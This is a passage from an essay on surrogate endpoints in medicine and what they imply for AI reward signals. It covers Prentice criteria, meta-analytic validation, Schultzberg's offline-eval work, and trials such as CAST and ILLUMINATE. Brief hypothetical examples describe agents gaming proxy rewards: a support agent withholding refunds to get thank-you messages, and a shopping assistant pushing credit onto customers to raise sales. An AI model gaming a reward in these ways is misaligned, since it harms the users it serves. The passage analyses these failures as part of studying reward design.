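where λ is the spread of T divided by the spread of S among people on the same treatment. Suppose a treatment raises both S and T by 5 units, the two are perfectly correlated within each group, and T varies half as much as S. The signal then predicts the effect on T exactly, with RE = 1 and ρ_Z = 1. PE is nonetheless 0.5, because λ is 0.5. The central criterion fails too, which suggests that it can reject a signal that would have been very useful.

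The relative effect is the more useful of the two numbers for choosing between policies, but only if it stays the same from one policy to the next. With the pills it is −5/30, or about −0.17. A company that had measured 0.3 with earlier bedtimes and applied it to the pills would have got the sign wrong. One experiment gives only one relative effect, so it can't show whether that number is stable, which is why statisticians moved on to comparing many trials.

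### Causes that the signal and the outcome share

Even a very large randomised experiment can give the wrong answer about the central criterion if an unmeasured factor affects both S and T. For example, stress can disrupt people's sleep and also make them feel unwell in other ways.

In a hypothetical group of 200 users, half have calm lives and half have stressful ones. Under the old policy, all the calm users sleep well and none of the stressed users do. A new policy gets 50 of the stressed users to sleep well. Among calm users, 90% feel well, compared with 60% of stressed users who sleep well and 30% of stressed users who don't. The new policy affects wellbeing only through sleep.

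The company doesn't know who is stressed. It sees that 90 of the 100 good sleepers (90%) feel well under the old policy, and 120 of 150 (80%) under the new one. People with the same signal therefore seem to do worse under the new policy, and the central criterion fails. The rate fell only because the good sleepers now include more stressed people. The policy harmed nobody, and the share of all people who feel well rose from 60% to 67.5%.

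Random assignment makes the two groups comparable as a whole, but the good sleepers in one group may still differ from those in the other, because the policy affects who sleeps well. In causal diagrams, a variable with two causes is called a collider. Sleep is a collider here because both the policy and stress affect it. Comparing only people with the same value of a collider can create an association between its causes.

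The error can also go the other way. If the new policy made good sleepers happier by some separate route, enough to raise their 80% to 90%, the company would see 90% and 30% under both policies. The signal would pass perfectly while missing part of the policy's effect. In *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, Kallus and Mao (2020) warn against treating the central criterion as a test of whether the treatment works only through the surrogate, because either can hold without the other. They consider the criterion very unlikely to hold in practice, since researchers can randomise a treatment but usually not the surrogate.

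The obvious remedy is to measure shared causes before the experiment starts and compare people who are alike on them. In this example, asking about stress at the start would solve the problem. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, include background characteristics in the criterion and still call it "a strong restriction" that is hard to assess. Their method starts with an estimate of the effect on T that doesn't rely on the criterion, and uses estimates that do only when the data suggest they would reduce the total error. To use this method, an agent's designers would need to keep measuring the true outcome for at least some users.

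### What the criteria ask of a reward

We can illustrate each criterion with a shopping assistant rewarded for sales. Let T be whether customers are still pleased with their purchases six months later.

| Criterion | What it requires of the reward signal |
|---|---|
| The policy changes S | The new assistant sells more, or less, than the old one |
| The policy changes T | Customers' later satisfaction differs between the two assistants |
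| S predicts T | Customers who spend more are more satisfied, or less, than those who spend little |
| S captures the whole effect | Two customers who each spent £50 are equally likely to be satisfied, whichever assistant served them |

Successful training almost guarantees that the policy changes the signal, so meeting this criterion is no evidence in the reward's favour. A company can check whether sales predict satisfaction using its existing records and a survey, but it needs a six-month experiment to measure the new assistant's effect on satisfaction. If the new assistant pressures people to buy, customers who spend £50 with it will probably be less satisfied than those who spend £50 with the old one, which would violate the central criterion.

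A more detailed signal can sometimes fix such a failure. For cancer trials in which tumours return in different parts of the body under different treatments, Prentice suggested that recording where they return, as well as whether they do, might make the criterion hold. In the sleep example, the designers could record pills and treat "seven hours with pills" as a separate level of the signal. If pills are the only other route by which the policy affects wellbeing, the signal would again capture the whole effect. Silver and Sutton's reward network could use such details, since it takes in the whole record of interactions. But the designers have to think of recording pills, and the next policy might keep people in bed in a way they don't record, such as by making them cancel evenings with friends.

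Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his standard. He cited a large trial of heart disease prevention in which blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol all improved without the expected fall in deaths. He suggested that the benefits might lag behind the measurements and might never fully make up for years of earlier risk. A fitness coach could have the same problem, because someone whose resting heart rate fell last month may be less healthy than someone who has had the same rate for twenty years.

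*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) proposes using a surrogate to derive rules for choosing treatments, then judging the surrogate by how well those rules do on the primary outcome. This test comes closer to how a reward works. For an agent, the equivalent would be to train a policy on the signal and then measure T.

Freedman and colleagues allow researchers to use a surrogate validated for one treatment to evaluate others thought to work through the same pathway. The designers of a newly trained policy may not know which pathway it works through.

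## Testing a signal across many experiments

Researchers can find out how much the relative effect varies from one change to the next by collecting many experiments that measured both the signal and the true outcome. They then check whether changes with larger effects on the signal also had larger effects on the outcome. Medical statisticians have used this method for over two decades, and in 2026 a researcher at Spotify adapted it to changes in AI products.

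### Two stages

Buyse and colleagues set out the method in 2000. In the first stage, researchers estimate two treatment effects in every trial. With i for the trial and j for the person, the equations are

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + error

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + error

These are the equations for a single trial, except that each trial now has its own baselines and its own effects, α_i on the surrogate and β_i on the true endpoint. In the second stage each trial becomes a single data point, and the researchers fit a line through the points:

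β_i = λ₀ + λ₁α_i + error

A fuller version also uses the surrogate's baseline, μ_Si, to help predict β_i.

Suppose the company with the sleep coach has run five large experiments, each testing a different change to the coach's advice, and waited three months each time to measure wellbeing. All effects are in percentage points.

| Experiment | More users sleeping seven hours (α) | More users feeling well (β) | Relative effect (β/α) |
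|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 0.44 |

The best-fitting line is β = 0.4α. If the company had run only experiment 2, it would have expected a 20-point gain in sleep to bring 12 points of wellbeing, but the same gain brought 6 points in experiment 4.

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for. In the table, the squared distances of β from its average of 6 add up to 50, and the squared distances from the line add up to 10, so R² is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. An R² of 1 would mean that the effect on sleep predicts the effect on wellbeing exactly, while 0 would mean that the line predicts it no better than the average of β does.

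The individual-level R² is the square of the adjusted association, ρ_Z, calculated within each of several trials. Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid only if the individual-level and trial-level R² are both close to 1. The company mostly needs the trial-level R², because it is choosing between policies.

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with time until the cancer progressed as the surrogate for survival. Four points are too few for a regression, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate small trial, which gave them 50 points. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89. They also split the trial of interferon for eye disease into 36 hospitals. The change in vision at six months predicted the change at a year less well, with a trial-level R² of 0.69 and an individual-level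 R² of 0.48, so they rejected the six-month change as a surrogate. Their earlier tests, which treated the eye trial as a single experiment, had been inconclusive.

The method can work even if a treatment has no effect on average, because its effects may still vary from trial to trial. The surrogate is useful if the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome vary together. A company should therefore keep the results of its failed experiments.

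The method requires a good number of experiments. In *The meta-analytic framework for the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008) analysed five trials of a schizophrenia drug, using a symptom scale as a surrogate for the doctor's overall impression of the patient. With the five trials as data points, the trial-level R² was 0.96. When they grouped patients by investigator instead, which gave 176 data points, it was 0.59. They warn that a regression on five points can look much better than it should, and the sleep coach's 0.8 may be too high for the same reason.

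### The smallest effect that is worth trusting

To decide what to do with a new change that raises the share of good sleepers by 7 points, the company needs the surrogate threshold effect, because an R² of 0.8 isn't enough. Burzykowski and Buyse proposed this measure in 2006. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the prediction interval for the effect on the true outcome lies entirely above zero.

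The line predicts a gain in wellbeing of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points. But the five past experiments varied around the line with a standard deviation of √(10/3), or about 1.8 points. If the next one is similar, a 95% interval extends about 1.96 × 1.8 = 3.6 points either side of the prediction, from −0.8 to 6.4, so the change might do harm. The lower end reaches zero when 0.4α = 3.6, so the threshold is 9 points.

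This calculation treats the line and the scatter around it as known, but five experiments give only rough estimates of them. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the threshold to about 16 points, and three of the five past changes fell short of that. More experiments would bring the threshold back towards 9 points but not below, because the remaining scatter comes from real differences between changes. Molenberghs and colleagues note that a surrogate can be valid in principle but not in practice, because researchers have too few trials to use it with confidence.

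The threshold also depends on how much the effects on the true outcome vary. If the line is known, the variance of the prediction is

(1 − R²) × Var(β)

where R² is the trial-level value. If β varies widely between trials, even a small unexplained share can leave a lot of doubt about the next one.

In one of the two smaller ovarian cancer trials, with 274 patients, the treatment lengthened the time to progression by about 28%. From this, Buyse and colleagues predicted that survival would be about 19% longer, with a 95% interval from roughly 8% shorter to 53% longer. The prediction was close to the actual increase of about 15%. But the intervals for all eight predictions they reported included zero effect, despite the trial-level R² of 0.94.

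### Bone density and fractures

Bone mineral density, a surrogate for fracture risk, recently passed this kind of test. The SABRE partnership (Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint) began in 2013 and collected individual patients' records from more than 50 randomised trials of osteoporosis drugs. Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, used the 22 placebo-controlled trials with suitable data, which had 122,235 participants. For each trial they calculated how much more hip bone density rose on the drug than on placebo, and how much the drug reduced the risk of fracture. They then fitted a line across the trials, giving more weight to those with more precise estimates of the fracture effect.

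Fourteen or fifteen of the trials, depending on the type of fracture, had measured bone density at 24 months.

| Fracture type | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spine, seen on X-ray | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 1.43% |
| Any except spine | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.72) | 2.13% |
| Hip | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65) | 3.07% |

If a new drug raises hip bone density by at least 1.43 percentage points more than placebo, it should therefore prevent some spine fractures, though possibly very few. A gain of about 3 points over placebo would be needed to predict a 30% reduction in these fractures.

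There is no agreed threshold for R², but Vilaca and colleagues mention a suggested target of 0.65. Bone density meets it for spine fractures but not for hip fractures, even though density is measured at the hip. One difficulty is that hip fractures were much rarer, with 837 in the analysis compared with 4,402 spine fractures. The intervals are also wide for both, because the analysis has only 14 data points despite including tens of thousands of patients.

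Measuring bone density earlier seems to weaken its link to fractures. At 12 months, R² was 0.59 for spine fractures and 0.27 for hip fractures, although the set of trials differed slightly.

On 19 December 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified the 24-month change in total hip bone density as a validated surrogate. Companies can now use it in place of fractures in late-stage trials of drugs for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, stresses that this validation is at the trial level, so it supports conclusions about a drug's average effect but doesn't establish that a particular woman whose bone density rises will avoid a fracture. Kawaguchi adds that a drug with a truly new mechanism may need further evidence.

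In *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) examined whether a drug's mechanism matters. Most osteoporosis drugs slow the breakdown of bone, but some build new bone. When they included only drugs that slow breakdown, the 24-month R² for spine fractures rose from 0.73 to 0.78. This is weak evidence that mechanism doesn't matter, because only two of the 14 trials tested other kinds of drug, and dropping them could hardly have changed the result much.

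The 12-month analysis is more informative because it included five such trials. Romosozumab raised bone density by about 6% in a year, far more than any other drug, and its effect on fractures was within the range the line predicted. Three drugs related to parathyroid hormone prevented more spine fractures than predicted, though their trials were small. These departures from the line favoured patients, but the 22 trials didn't include fluoride, which raised bone density without preventing fractures.

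The FDA often approves drugs based on surrogates, but few surrogates have been through a formal review like this. The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR, 2024) announced that bone density would be the first surrogate endpoint to qualify under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Some surrogates that haven't qualified, such as blood pressure, still have good evidence behind them.

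SABRE could test bone density as a surrogate only because regulators had insisted on fracture trials for more than three decades. If they had accepted bone density from the beginning, companies would have had little reason to count fractures, and SABRE would have had far less data to check whether the surrogate worked.

### Product changes in place of trials

Software companies can run experiments much faster than drug companies. A public archive from the news site Upworthy contains 32,487 tests of headlines and similar elements. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the two-stage idea to AI products and treats each change, such as a new prompt or a different model, as a trial.

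In Schultzberg's setting, S is the score on an offline evaluation, in which a language model typically grades a sample of the product's outputs. T is what an A/B test measures among real users. For a customer-support agent, T could be whether the agent solved the problem without handing it to a human and without the customer getting in touch again within seven days. Silver and Sutton would count this T as a possible grounded reward, so Schultzberg's paper doesn't test whether such rewards are good for people. But the mathematics is the same if S is sales and T is satisfaction six months later.

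Schultzberg proves that the Prentice criteria and the trial-level association are independent, meaning that either can hold perfectly while the other fails.

The criteria can hold in every experiment even when the association across experiments is absent. Suppose every change raises the signal by 1 or 2 points and moves the outcome up or down by 1 point, with each decided separately by chance. Within each experiment, the change affects the outcome only through the signal. For example, one change might raise the signal by 2 points in an experiment where each extra point lowers the outcome by half a point. This experiment and all the others satisfy the criteria. But the effect of each extra point on the outcome differs between experiments, so even if the company knows that its next change raises the signal by 2 points, the chance of harm is still 50%.

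In the opposite case, each change raises the signal and the outcome by equal amounts, so its effect on the signal exactly predicts its effect on the outcome. Each user's signal also contains random noise unrelated to the outcome. If two users have the same high signal and only one had the new version, the user with the old version is more likely to have reached that signal through noise and will probably have a worse outcome. The central criterion therefore fails in every experiment, even though the signal is excellent for choosing between changes.

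A signal may therefore pass the tests for a single experiment and be useless for choosing the next policy, or fail them and be excellent for that purpose. The company has to look across experiments to learn whether the signal helps it choose.

### What noise does to the comparison

The effects in each experiment are only estimates, and errors in them usually make a signal look worse than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the evaluation score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so real differences account for 4/5 of the variance that the team sees. For the outcome, the true variance and the error variance are both 0.09, so real differences account for half. If the true R² is 0.6, the team will see about

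0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and may abandon a useful signal.

The team can correct for this noise by estimating the error variances from each experiment and subtracting them before calculating R². Schultzberg simulated 200 past changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. The uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, and the corrected one was too high by 0.03, although a typical corrected estimate was still off by about 0.17. The correction matters less when the errors are small compared with the real differences between experiments. Burzykowski's *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints* reports ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer where it raised R² from 0.93 to 0.98.

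Noise can also make a signal look better than it is if the same people supply both measurements. When the group with the new version happens to include more healthy people, it will do better on both sleep and wellbeing, even if the new version has no effect. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the two measurements raised the estimated R² to 0.98 when the true value was 0.60. Grounded rewards are especially prone to this problem, because a shop would normally get its sales figures and satisfaction scores from the same customers. The shop could avoid this by measuring sales in a random half of its customers and satisfaction in the other half.

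A larger sample doesn't correct the error when a measurement is less accurate under one version than the other. In Schultzberg's example, a grader recognises 90% of good answers from the old version but only 87% from the new one, so a real improvement of 2 points appears as a drop of 0.25 points. Similarly, a watch that misses exercise on a bike would lower a coach's score for recommending cycling.

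Noise also affects which signal a company should choose. Suppose complaints have a trial-level R² of 0.9 with later satisfaction, but are so rare that real differences make up only 30% of the variation in their measured effects between experiments. Clicks have an R² of only 0.5, but are so plentiful that real differences make up 80%. The measured effect on complaints then accounts for 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the variation in the true effect on satisfaction, while the measured effect on clicks accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, so clicks are the better choice. With ten times as many users per experiment, the figures become 73% for complaints and 49% for clicks, so complaints are better. Schultzberg cites *Choosing a proxy metric from past experiments* (Tripuraneni and colleagues, 2024), work from Google on using past A/B tests to choose metrics while accounting for noise.

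### How many A/B tests a signal can replace

Schultzberg derives a decision rule from the trial-level relationship. The team releases a change if the probability that it improves the outcome is at least 90%, drops it if that probability is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test otherwise. If the true R² is 0.6, the team releases changes that raise the evaluation score by at least 2.94 points and drops those that lower it by at least 3.02.

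Under this rule the team releases 14% of changes straight away, drops 6%, and still has to test the other 80%. With an R² of 0.9 it would have to test about 57%. Even a good signal therefore replaces only a minority of A/B tests, at least at this level of risk. An agent in training has no equivalent of the middle category, the changes that need a test, because training adjusts the policy towards higher reward whether the gain is large or small.

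In a real example, Schultzberg took 183 headline changes from 183 Upworthy tests and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, rate how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get. The outcome was the share of people who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, with real differences making up 93% of the variation in ratings and 74% of the variation in clicks, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. A headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a scale of 0 to 100 for the change to be released without a test, so under the rule every change needed an A/B test.

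Clarity predicts clicks poorly, which isn't surprising because a vague headline can make people curious. R² is the same in both directions, so clicks predict clarity equally poorly. These 183 changes therefore give a news site little reason to expect that rewarding an agent for clicks would produce clear headlines. The ratings came from a language model, though, and readers might have judged the headlines differently.

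### Audits after release

When a team releases changes based on a signal alone, it stops measuring their outcomes, so it loses the data that would reveal a problem with the signal. These are also the changes where a mistake would do harm. Schultzberg proves that any share of them could be harmful without affecting the data from the remaining A/B tests.

The proposed solution is a random audit, in which the team runs A/B tests on a random sample of the changes it would have released anyway. This doesn't delay the release, because most users can get the new version immediately while a small group keeps the old one.

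Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes per round. From the seventh round on, changes that raised the true evaluation score by more than 2 points did less and less for users, as could happen if developers learned to optimize for the grader. Without audits, the team still released about 19 changes a round, and 31% of them failed to help or did harm, although the promised maximum was 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests caught the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the team audited 40% of its releases, it caught the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds, and went back to testing everything. The number of bad releases from round seven onward fell from 59 to 23 per run.

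An audit can't finish until the outcome it measures is known. A support team knows within a week whether a customer has come back, but a health coach might have to wait years to learn whether its users are healthier, so three or four rounds of audits would take a very long time. Drug regulators could run a similar audit by asking for fracture counts for an occasional new osteoporosis drug, but they would face the same wait.

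### Whether the next change is like the last ones

The method assumes that the next intervention comes from the same population as the past ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper, and no amount of past data can establish it.

Pooling different kinds of change can make a signal look more useful than it is. Schultzberg describes two classes of change in which the signal has no trial-level association with the outcome. The average effect on both the signal and the outcome is −3 in one class and +3 in the other. Pooling the classes gives an R² of 0.81, because the signal distinguishes the good class from the bad one, but it can't help a team choose between two changes of the same class. If small prompt edits and replacements of the whole model differ in this way, a company that pools them could wrongly trust the signal to choose between two prompt edits or two models.

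Past experiments may also be a biased sample. If a team ran A/B tests only on changes that had already looked good on the signal, the usual correction for noise can remove more variation than the data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this produces an estimated R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6. The team can fix the estimate only if it knows the rule it used to select the changes.

The sleep coach's next policy might be the one that gets people to take sleeping pills. It raises the share of good sleepers by 30 points, well above the threshold of 16. The line predicts that wellbeing will rise by 12 points, but it falls by 5. If the company had tested pills earlier, as a sixth experiment, R² would have been 0.02 instead of 0.8, and the company would not have relied on sleep as a signal.

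Buyse and colleagues describe the assumption for a new drug as a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology. Researchers who know how a drug acts on bone can at least argue that it resembles earlier ones. That argument is harder to make for a policy that training selected because it raises the signal. A fairer comparison would use earlier policies from the same training procedure, each tested against the true outcome, but the company would need dozens of them.

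## How an intervention can improve the signal and harm people

The sleeping-pill policy is hypothetical, but several real treatments have improved a surrogate while harming the people who took them. *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) classifies the ways a surrogate can mislead by the causal paths through which a treatment affects the patient. The surrogate may not be on any path to the true outcome. It may be on one path, while the outcome also depends on others that the treatment doesn't affect. The treatment may also have effects that don't go through the surrogate.

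Five randomized trials show how such failures have harmed patients. Each measured both the surrogate and the harm. The figures come from the main reports of CAST (Echt and colleagues), ILLUMINATE (Barter and colleagues), ACCORD (the ACCORD Study Group), the fluoride trial (Riggs and colleagues), and BELLINI (Kumar and colleagues).

| Trial | Patients and treatment | Surrogate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
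| CAST (1991) | 1,498 people who had had a heart attack; encainide or flecainide against placebo | Extra heartbeats fell by at least 80% | 63 deaths on the drugs, 26 on placebo |
| ILLUMINATE (2007) | 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease; torcetrapib plus a statin against the statin alone | HDL cholesterol rose by 72%, LDL fell by 25% | 93 deaths with torcetrapib, 59 without |
| ACCORD (2008) | 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes; intensive against standard control of blood sugar | Glycated haemoglobin of 6.4% against 7.5% | 257 deaths with intensive control, 203 with standard |
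| Fluoride (1990) | 202 women with osteoporosis; sodium fluoride against placebo | Bone density in the spine rose by 35% | 72 fractures outside the spine on fluoride, 24 on placebo |
| BELLINI (2020) | 291 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer; venetoclax against placebo, on top of two other drugs | Median time without progression of 22.4 months against 11.5 | 41 of 194 died on venetoclax, 11 of 97 on placebo |

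### Signals off the path

A surrogate can reflect the outcome without contributing to it. In one causal diagram in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a cancer treatment affects both the surrogate and survival, but the two effects are independent, so the effect on the surrogate doesn't predict the effect on survival.

Five-year survival rates are an extreme case, because they can rise even when no one lives longer. They measure the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. Suppose a man will die of prostate cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, he counts as a death, but if screening finds the same cancer at 60, he counts as a survivor, even though he still dies at 70. A reader of Andrew Gelman's blog quotes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer on a claim Rudy Giuliani made while running for president, that men with prostate cancer had an 82% chance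 of surviving it in the United States and only 44% in England. Death rates from prostate cancer were basically the same in the two countries. Across the 20 most common solid tumours, the correlation between five-year survival and mortality was zero.

HDL cholesterol, often called "good cholesterol", was a more plausible surrogate. People with more of it have fewer heart attacks, and the drug torcetrapib raised it by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. The makers stopped the ILLUMINATE trial early, in December 2006, because too many patients on the drug were dying. Patients on torcetrapib had a 58% higher risk of death and a 25% higher risk of a major cardiovascular event.

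Later research suggests that raising HDL does little to prevent heart attacks. In 2012 Voight and colleagues studied people with a genetic variant that raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats. Based on the usual association between HDL and heart attacks, they expected these people to have about 13% fewer heart attacks, but their rate was the same as everyone else's. Two more drugs of torcetrapib's type, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, also raised HDL without preventing heart attacks. A fourth, anacetrapib, cut coronary events by 9%, but it also lowered other kinds of cholesterol enough to account for the benefit.

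That explains why torcetrapib didn't help, but a useless change in HDL can't have caused the deaths. The drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt. The later drugs had little or no effect on either, and they didn't increase deaths. Most researchers therefore blame side effects specific to torcetrapib, although they couldn't prove from the trial which one was responsible.

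If a customer-support agent were rewarded for thank-you messages, the messages would be an off-path signal. Satisfied customers write more of them, so a manager can learn something from counting them. But the messages don't make anyone satisfied, and the agent could get more of them by asking. Asking would waste a little of the customers' time. The agent would do real harm only if it did something worse to get the messages, such as withholding a refund until the customer wrote one.

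### One path among several

Even a surrogate that contributes to the outcome may account for only part of it. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* that how patients feel, function and survive often reflects several factors. In his talk *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, DeMets adds that a surrogate may correlate with one clinical outcome and not with others.

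High blood sugar damages small blood vessels, including those in the eye, and people with diabetes also have more heart attacks. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering blood sugar towards normal would prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. It set targets for glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The intensive group aimed for below 6%, and the standard group aimed for 7 to 7.9%.

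*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes the ACCORD Eye study, which followed 2,856 of the participants. The study's 2010 report found that diabetic eye disease progressed in 7.3% of the intensive group and 10.4% of the standard group. Non-fatal heart attacks were also less common in the intensive group. But after an average of 3.5 years, the death rate was 22% higher with intensive treatment, and the investigators ended that part of the trial. The 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from 1% to 46%, so chance could account for much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

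Nobody has established why more people died in the intensive group. Bonds and colleagues concluded in 2010 that dangerously low blood sugar didn't explain the difference between the groups, although 10.5% of the intensive group had an episode that needed medical help, compared with 3.5% of the standard group. In both groups, people who had such episodes were more likely to die. Riddle and colleagues found, also in 2010, that the excess deaths were mostly among people whose blood sugar had stayed high despite intensive treatment. This suggests that the cause was something about the attempt to lower blood sugar, or about the people in whom the attempt failed, rather than low blood sugar itself.

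How doctors lower blood sugar may matter more than how far it falls. In ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 people with diabetes, doctors lowered glycated haemoglobin to 6.5%, almost the same level as in ACCORD, but they did so more slowly and with a different mix of drugs, and deaths didn't increase. Similarly, a diet coach rewarded for getting users to a target weight could do it over a year or in six weeks, and the final weight would be the same.

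Bone strength depends on how much mineral the bone contains and how well that mineral is arranged. In the fluoride trial, women with osteoporosis took 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo for four years, and everyone took calcium. Fluoride increased bone density by 35% in the spine and 12% at the neck of the thigh bone. New spine fractures were about as common in both groups, with 163 on fluoride and 136 on placebo, but other fractures were three times as common on fluoride. Researchers later attributed this mainly to the quality of the new bone, since fluoride enters the mineral crystals and can make bone denser but more brittle. The drugs in the trials that later validated bone density as a surrogate may not have this effect.

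A language tutor rewarded for the size of a pupil's vocabulary could teach an English speaker a thousand Spanish words like "hospital", "animal" and "chocolate", because these are the easiest to teach. The pupil would know more words but would still be unable to ask a basic question in Spanish.

### Effects that bypass the signal

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case of a misleading surrogate endpoint. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s often prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. Each patient in the trial first tried one or more of these drugs. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% were then randomly assigned to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

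The drug had therefore passed the surrogate test in every patient who took it. After an average of ten months, 8.3% of those on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. An interim report in 1989, which counted only deaths and cardiac arrests due to arrhythmia, had found a 3.6-fold increase. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that flecainide killed more than 50,000 people. That figure can only be rough, because nobody could tell which individual deaths the drug had caused.

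The leading explanation is that the drugs slow the heart's electrical signals. This usually suppresses extra beats, but in a heart with scarred tissue or a poor blood supply, a slowed signal can circle back and set off a fatal rhythm. Counts of extra beats did not reveal this risk because the fatal rhythms were rare and sudden.

Much as CAST did in its trial period, a personalised agent tries several approaches on each user and keeps whichever improves that user's signal. This avoids approaches that fail to improve the signal, so it feels safer than applying one policy to everyone, but it doesn't protect users from effects the signal doesn't measure. A shopping assistant might learn which customers respond to discounts and which to offers of credit, and the second group might spend more, but the sales figures would not include the interest those customers pay.

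BELLINI also shows that a surrogate can mislead even when it partly includes the outcome. Cancer researchers usually measure progression-free survival, the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies, whichever comes first, so every death before progression counted against venetoclax. But progression was much more common than death, so the combined rate of progression or death was still 37% lower with venetoclax than with placebo, even though the death rate was about twice as high.

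Venetoclax blocks BCL-2, a protein that keeps some cancer cells alive but that healthy immune cells also need. Patients on venetoclax went longer without progression, but eight of them died of infections during treatment, while none on placebo did. Later analyses found the clearest benefit in patients whose cancer cells had a particular genetic change or made a lot of BCL-2. By the final analysis, after nearly four years, the death rate was only about 19% higher on venetoclax, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

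Designers often add a penalty for a harm to the reward, but the penalty may be too small to prevent it. Suppose a shopping assistant gets one point per sale and loses five points for each customer who falls into serious debt. A policy that produces 1,000 more sales and puts 50 more people into serious debt gains a net 750 points. The reward counts the harm, as progression-free survival counts deaths, but training would still favour the policy.

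### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the most misleading case the surrogate paradox, in which an intervention has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true outcome, but the intervention has a negative effect on the true outcome. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet the Prentice criteria or some stricter standards. Other statisticians use the term more loosely. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), for example, requires only a positive association between the surrogate and the true outcome, not a causal effect.

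The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out:

- Might the intervention harm the true outcome by a route that doesn't go through the surrogate?
- Might the surrogate and the outcome go together only because of confounding, meaning that something else affects both?
- Might the intervention change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

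If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", the surrogate is more likely to show correctly whether the treatment helps or harms. The answers depend on judgement, and people who know the treatment well may still get them wrong, as many heart specialists in the 1980s would have by answering "probably not" for flecainide.

CAST and ILLUMINATE illustrate the first question. As an example of confounding, suppose a shop finds that well-off customers spend £100 a month and rate their satisfaction at 8 out of 10, while customers with less money spend £20 and rate it at 6. Each extra £20 of spending then goes with half a point more satisfaction. But having more money raises both spending and satisfaction, and spending £20 more than intended lowers a customer's satisfaction by 0.2. An assistant that persuades everyone to spend another £20 improves the signal, which is spending. The shop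 expects satisfaction to rise by 0.5, but it falls by 0.2. This is a paradox only in the looser sense, because spending has no positive effect on satisfaction here.

The third source is the hardest to notice, because it can cause harm without side effects or confounding. For example, a maths tutor might be rewarded for the hours its pupils practise each week. Of every 100 pupils, 70 are keen and practise for six hours. They already practise too much, so another hour would cut into their sleep and lower their test scores by 0.2 points. The other 30 are struggling and practise for three hours, and each extra hour would raise their scores by one point. A new version of the tutor sets harder problems. The keen pupils enjoy these and practise for an hour more, while the struggling pupils get discouraged and practise for an hour less.

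| | Keen pupils (70%) | Struggling pupils (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in practice (hours) | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |
| Effect of one more hour on the score | −0.2 | +1 | +0.16 |
| Change in the score | −0.2 | −1 | −0.44 |

Practice rises by an average of 0.4 hours, and an extra hour for everyone would raise the average score by 0.16 points. The company would multiply the two and expect a gain of 0.064 points. In fact, the average score falls by 0.44 points, and every pupil does worse.

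The multiplication fails because an average of products isn't the product of the averages. If a is the change in a person's signal and b is the effect of one unit of the signal on that person's outcome, then

average of a × b = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance measures whether the people whose signal rises most also benefit most from a rise. Here it is −0.504, because the tutor increases practice among pupils who don't need it and reduces it among those who do. The two terms add up to −0.44. If b were the same for everyone, the covariance would be zero and the company's multiplication would be right.

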